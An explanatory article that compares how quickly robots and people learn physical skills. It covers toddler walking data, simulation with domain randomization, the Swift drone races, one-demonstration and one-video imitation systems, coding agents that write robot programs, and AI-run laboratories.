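Robots have learned several physical skills with less than an hour of practice, and a drone whose main training took about 50 minutes beat champion pilots. So results from a computer can carry over to the physical world, at least for particular skills. But these short times nearly always leave out other help the robot had, such as a simulator, a large store of robot recordings or a person who guided its fingers. None of the experiments below had people and robots learn the same task on equal terms.

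### How much toddlers practise

Walking is a useful starting point because children and robots both learn it, and psychologists have counted how much practice children get. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues filmed infants during free play, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied walking along a straight, even path. They filmed more than 130 infants, plus 15 at home, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mini marathons*.

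Infants between 12 and 19 months old averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. One of the researchers recalls in Popular Science that the rate rose to about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver wasn't playing with the child. Press reports converted the averages to 14,208 steps and 102 falls a day, equal to six hours at the hourly rate. At that daily rate, an infant would take about 426,000 steps and fall 3,000 times in a month.

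New walkers fell about as often as experienced crawlers but covered more ground, which may be why infants give up crawling when they are already good at it. The new walkers improved quickly, taking more steps and falling less.

These numbers measure how much practice toddlers get, not how much they need. Toddlers' legs and brains are also growing during those months, so some of the improvement might have come with less practice. Toddlers are also learning about stairs, toys and other people on the same walks.

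Children learning to walk also vary their practice, constantly turning, stopping and changing direction. *Variety Wins* used simulated soccer-playing robots to test whether this variety helps, because researchers could not restrict children to a fixed walking course for comparison. The robots learned better with varied practice, which engineers also rely on when they train robots in simulation.

### Making a simulator wrong in many ways

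A robot that fell 17 times an hour would soon need repairs. In a simulator, falls do no damage and thousands of virtual robots can practise at once, but what they learn may fail on a real robot because of the sim-to-real gap. The simulator uses values for the friction of the floor, the weight of each leg and the delay before a motor responds, and all of these will be slightly wrong. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap because it finds whatever earns a reward in the simulator, including movements that work only because of these errors. For example, a virtual robot may learn to slide one foot over a floor that is a little too slippery, and a real robot that makes the same movement may trip.

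Touch is especially hard to simulate. *HiFun* (Huang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) lists material deformation, changes in friction and fine force feedback as reasons why precise finger skills transfer unreliably.

Engineers can measure the real robot and correct the simulator. They also use a less obvious remedy called *domain randomization*, which makes the simulator wrong in many different ways. Before each practice run, the program draws the friction, weights and delays at random from a chosen range. Training then looks for the controller with the highest average reward:

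average reward = mean of R(controller, ξ) over all random draws of ξ

Here ξ is one set of physical values, and R is the reward that the controller earns in a simulator with those values. A controller can't depend on one exact level of friction if the level keeps changing. If the range includes something close to the real values, the physical world is one more variation. But if the range is too wide, the robot needs more practice to cope with all the cases, and it will walk slowly on carpet because it has to be ready for ice on every step.

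OpenAI tested the remedy in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), in which a robot hand turned a block to show a specified face. Training used about 100 years of simulated experience, which a large computer cluster produced in 50 hours. On the physical hand, the controller typically completed 13 turns in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A controller trained without the random variations typically completed none, which is strong evidence that the remedy works, at least for that hand and block.

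### Swift against the champions

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, combined simulation with corrections from real flights. Their drone, Swift, competed in first-person-view racing, where pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while watching its live video through goggles. One part of the system worked out Swift's speed and position from its onboard sensors, and a neural network then chose the next command.

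The network learned by trial and error in a simulator, so crashes during training did not damage real drones. Its main training run covered 100 million simulated steps and took about 50 minutes on a desktop computer. If each step represented a hundredth of a second, that is about 280 hours of simulated flight.

According to Elektroniknet, the team then flew the real drone with the help of an external positioning system and used the recordings to make the simulator more realistic. They then trained the network some more in the corrected simulator.

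The races took place in June 2022 in an airport hangar near Zurich. NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, describes a track of seven square gates in an area 25 metres on a side. The Split-S manoeuvre required the drone to half-roll and dive at full speed. Swift raced against three champions, Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had a week to practise on the track, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*.

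Swift won 15 of the 25 races, according to Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game*, and its best lap was half a second faster than the best human one. The wins are good evidence that Swift could match the champions but only weak evidence that it was better, because an equally good racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. The lap time is more convincing evidence that Swift was better.

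Neither Swift's 50 minutes of training nor the pilots' week of practice covers all the learning involved. The pilots had already raced for years. Swift relied on a simulator that experts had built, data from real flights and a controller meant for this one course. The pilots also coped better with change, while Swift had trouble when, for example, the lighting was brighter than in training.

Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift also reacted faster than expert pilots, with a delay between sensing and acting of 40 milliseconds, compared with the pilots' average of 220. This is one of the clearest cases of faster components giving a machine an advantage in the physical world, but the shorter delay helped Swift to fly rather than to learn.

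Autonomous drones have since won outside their makers' own facilities. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single camera beat three former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

### Twenty minutes to walk, an hour to use a drill

Robots can also learn without a simulator. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine put a four-legged robot on the ground with an untrained controller and let it learn by trial and error. It was walking after about 20 minutes. In the same time, an average toddler takes about 790 steps and falls five or six times, and still walks unsteadily afterward.

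The comparison with a child favors the robot, because standing on four legs is much easier than standing on two, and the engineers had limited the joints to movements around a sensible standing pose. A foal would be a fairer comparison. Foals usually walk within hours of birth, with much of the ability already built in. Still, the experiment shows that a machine does not always need weeks or months to learn in the physical world.

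Controlling robot hands is harder to learn than controlling legs. The HiFun system of Huang and colleagues learned six tasks with robot hands, including driving a screw with a power drill, dispensing liquid from a pipette and working a thin tool handle out of a block of foam. It reached an average success rate of 98.3 per cent, measured over 50 trials per task, "within one hour of online training".

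That hour covers only the last of several stages. To begin with, a person moves the robot's fingers through the motion by hand. The robot then practises the motion and learns small corrections from its force sensors:

finger position = demonstrated position + a limited, learned correction

Once this hand skill works, the engineers freeze it. A second controller then has to learn only where to move the arm and when to use the hand. It starts from one demonstration, which the system varies to produce 100 practice runs in an average of 19 minutes. Online training then takes an average of 46 minutes, during which an operator can take over the arm or trigger the hand skill with a button.

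The robot learned to coordinate its arm and hand within an hour, but learning the whole skill took longer. Splitting up the problem helped considerably. When the team had a single controller learn to move the whole arm and hand, with the same help from the operator and up to the same hour, it succeeded only 13.7 per cent of the time. With the drill, this controller got the arm into place in 62 per cent of trials but completed the task in only 30 per cent. Systems that imitated 200 recorded demonstrations did better, averaging up to 41.7 per cent, but recording the demonstrations took 95 minutes per task.

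Huang and colleagues didn't time any people. An adult new to pipettes would presumably need minutes, after decades of handling other things.

### Eight robots and their software engineers

In HiFun, people still had to watch the robot and correct it. ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, gives most of that work to AI coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs by themselves. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes how an agent, with some human feedback, first builds what it needs to practise alone. It writes a routine that resets the table after each attempt and another that recognises success, based on a few minutes of example video. Then it reads research papers, changes the training program and tries the result on a two-armed robot.

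In one task, Push-T, the robot slides a T-shaped block into a marked position. A single robot took about five hours before it succeeded every time. Eight robots, each with its own agent, cut this to about two hours by sharing their code.

| Task | One robot | Eight robots | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | from 5 to 16 hours |
| Inserting a pin | over 90 minutes | about 40 minutes | from 1.5 to over 5 hours |

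Eight times as many robots therefore made learning less than three times as fast, and the group used more than three times as much practice. Large batches similarly shorten a language model's training but use more data, although with the robots, some of the waste comes from agents pursuing different ideas that don't all work.

The researchers tested three coding agents, based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, on Push-T. All three solved it in simulation, but only one solved it on the physical robot. The researchers blamed the failures on friction, the robot's dynamics and the unpredictable way the block moved. The sample is small and newer models are stronger, but anyone who looked only at the simulated results would have thought the three agents equally good.

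### A thousand demonstrations

A robot can skip much of the trial and error if someone shows it what to do. Language models learned from a huge supply of human examples, but no comparable stock of robot data exists (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). The usual way to collect such data is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera footage and the robot's movements. Each recording takes up a robot and a person for as long as the task lasts. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

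Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught one robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks from a single demonstration of each. This took under 24 hours of the demonstrator's time, or less than a minute and a half per task. Several earlier systems had averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task, and work on difficult two-handed tasks had suggested that they need about 8,000 each.

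Their method, MT3, treats a task as two movements. To plug something in, the robot has to get the plug in front of the socket, and any route will do. It then has to push the plug in, which calls for one precise motion. Given a new task, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It searches its stored demonstrations for one with a similar description and an object of similar shape.
2. It works out how the new object is placed compared with the one in the demonstration.
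3. It moves its gripper to the matching starting position.
4. It replays the recorded motion from there.

In a controlled comparison on a smaller set of tasks, MT3 with three demonstrations per task beat every other method tested, even when the others had 50. MT3 works because similar objects can be handled in similar ways. For example, mugs differ in size, but people pick them all up in much the same way.

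MT3 is efficient because of what its designers built in, but this also limits it. The robot does not adjust the replayed motion if the object slips. Each task is a single interaction, so clearing a table would need another program to combine many interactions. A network that learned whole movements for itself did worse than MT3 with few demonstrations, but the gap narrowed as the number approached 50, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the network to overtake MT3 with enough data.

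The MT3 paper also mentions that other primates learn to handle objects from fewer than five demonstrations and rodents from fewer than ten. MT3 needs only one per task. But an animal has to work out what a demonstrator with a different body is trying to achieve, while MT3 gets a recording made with its own arm.

### Watching a person do it once

HOST, a system from a Chinese research group, works from one video of a person doing a task, so it has to translate from a human body to a robot's. As the robot works, it estimates how far through the task it is, predicts what its cameras should see next if it keeps up with the video, and derives its movements from that prediction, all without changing its weights. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 50 tasks that needed skills absent from its training data, with 20 trials of each.

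| | HOST | Best rival, retrained for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per new task | 1 human video | 50 robot demonstrations |
| Time to acquire the skill | 29 seconds | about 4 hours |
| Success on new tasks | 62% | 56% |
| Effect on older skills | none | success fell to 43% |

The six-point lead in success is too small to mean much, but the difference in time is very large. HOST also avoids catastrophic forgetting because its weights do not change. The best competing system that was shown the same kind of video without retraining succeeded only about 19 per cent of the time.

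The 29 seconds don't include HOST's earlier training on 193,462 robot recordings of 229 tasks and 5,847 videos of people. If each robot recording lasted half a minute, they add up to about 1,600 hours, or 200 eight-hour days of teleoperation. An adult who copies a new movement from a video also draws on years of practice, so the earlier training doesn't invalidate the result. HOST's result measures how quickly a trained system can pick up a related skill, as ARC-AGI-3 does for games. HOST still failed more than a third of the time, and nobody measured how often people succeed at these tasks after one viewing.

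### Robots that run on written programs

An AI agent can also give a robot a new skill by writing a program for it. Practice then mostly changes code instead of weights. In *GaP*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) use several agents that break a task into parts and assemble a program from a library of more than 50 ready-made skills, such as finding an object or planning a grasp. The agents run the program in a simulator, look at why it fails and rewrite it until it stops improving. When objects appeared in varied positions, *GaP* succeeded 93 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for models that had learned to control robots from recordings.

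Ken Goldberg's group at Berkeley used this approach to have a robot wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge. Zhang (2026) describes the experiment in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a video of a real robot doing the job and access to simulation software. In less than an hour, the model built a simulation of the scene in which the sponge deformed under pressure. It then wrote a control program and tested it in the simulation, and the physical robot wiped the rod successfully.

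On one attempt, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked the rod over. The researchers gave the model the video of the failure, and the model corrected both the simulation and the program. The video contained information that the model could not have learned from any amount of practice in the original simulator.

Goldberg calls the approach a paradigm shift and compares it to the arrival of the World Wide Web, according to Alto Adige's *Al via i programmi di IA per controllare i robot*. In a more modest first commercial result, the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics used the approach to update its machines, and each robot now sorts over 15,000 more parcels a year, or about 41 a day.

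These agents also get a lot of help. In *Flip Anything with Agentic Robotics Self-Learning* (2026), an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 developed a program for turning objects over with two arms, but it had exact computer models of all 24 objects and practised on them in simulation. Earlier in 2026, a test called CaP-X measured how much such help matters. The Decoder reports that none of the twelve leading models tested could match human-written robot programs in a single attempt, and that even the best failed without human-designed building blocks. More computing time per task narrowed the gap. By November, agents depended somewhat less on prepared parts. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes RAX, in which an agent explores without hand-designed movements, given at most a few pictures of the goal or a few demonstrations, and turns whatever works into a program.

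### Learning sooner and moving faster

A robot may learn a job quickly but do it very slowly. HomeBody, from Stanford and Caltech, uses GPT-6 Astra to control a humanoid robot through five ready-made skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, built a digital copy of the room as a memory, and then threw out spoiled milk and fetched a person's pills from a drawer. It needed no training data from that kitchen. But it stood still between movements while the model was processing, and the makers sped up parts of their video by a factor of 14.

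Goldberg says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots can now run a half marathon faster than a person but are far less dexterous than people. The race time depends a lot on motors and batteries, and doesn't show how long the robot took to learn to run.

Robots that learn by imitation usually move at the speed of the demonstrations, which are slow if a person gave them by remote control. The robots can't just replay the motion at triple speed, because the motors lag behind and objects swing or slip in ways that never occurred in the demonstrations. *SAIL* (2025), a system designed to deal with these problems, ran learned skills on physical robots at up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations. The speedup applied only to performing the skills, since the robots needed as many demonstrations as before to learn them.

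### Laboratories run by AI

Learning a skill that people already have is easier to measure than discovering something nobody knows. Automated laboratories come closer to testing discovery. In one of them, a model chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next round.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had run such a laboratory to find cheaper ways of making a protein outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients over six rounds. Its best recipe cost about 40 per cent less than the previous record. The system beat that record after three rounds, which took about two months.

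The recipe was a modest piece of new knowledge that no one could have found by reading. The pace fits Amdahl's law because a model can design a round of experiments in minutes or hours, but the mixtures need time to react, and people still had to prepare materials and improve the procedures. Most of the gain came from testing thousands of mixtures side by side. The work involved only one protein. It also included no comparison with a human team using the same robots and budget, so it isn't clear how much of the success was due to GPT-5's choices.

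It can be hard to tell whether a laboratory has learned anything. In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that its A-Lab had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days of continuous work. Chemists who reviewed the published data the next year concluded that it had made no new materials. They thought the software had misread the X-ray measurements and often mistaken known, disordered compounds for new, ordered ones. The robots had mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but the main problem was identifying what they had made.

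### The cases side by side

| Case | Practice or data for the task | Clock time | Built in or learned beforehand | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddlers walking | 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour | months | evolution, a year of life | they are the baseline |
| OpenAI's robot hand | about 100 simulated years | 50 hours | simulator | none |
| Swift | 100 million simulated steps, some real flights | 50 minutes for the main run | simulator, one known track | three champions, after a week's practice |
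| Four-legged robot, 2022 | 20 minutes of real walking | 20 minutes | limits on joint movement | none |
| HiFun | 100 practice runs, then up to an hour with an operator | about an hour, after hand training | separately trained hand skill | none |
| ENPIRE, Push-T | 5 to 16 robot-hours | 5 hours with one robot, 2 with eight | coding agent, reset and success checks | none |
| MT3 | one demonstration per task | under 90 seconds each | two-part method, object matching | none |
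| HOST | one human video | 29 seconds | 193,462 robot recordings | none |
| Berkeley's wiping robot | one video, simulated trials, at least one real failure | under an hour for the simulation alone | GPT-6 Astra, skill library | none |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | over 36,000 mixtures | two months to beat the record | published research, automated laboratory | earlier record only |

The Swift races were the only tests in which people and a machine did the same physical task, but they compared racers who had already trained, not how fast each learned. The pilots' week of practice could have provided the data on human learning. If the team had timed every human lap from the first day and flown Swift after every few minutes of its training, the two learning curves could at least have been plotted on the same chart, with notes on the pilots' earlier years of flying and Swift's use of a simulator.
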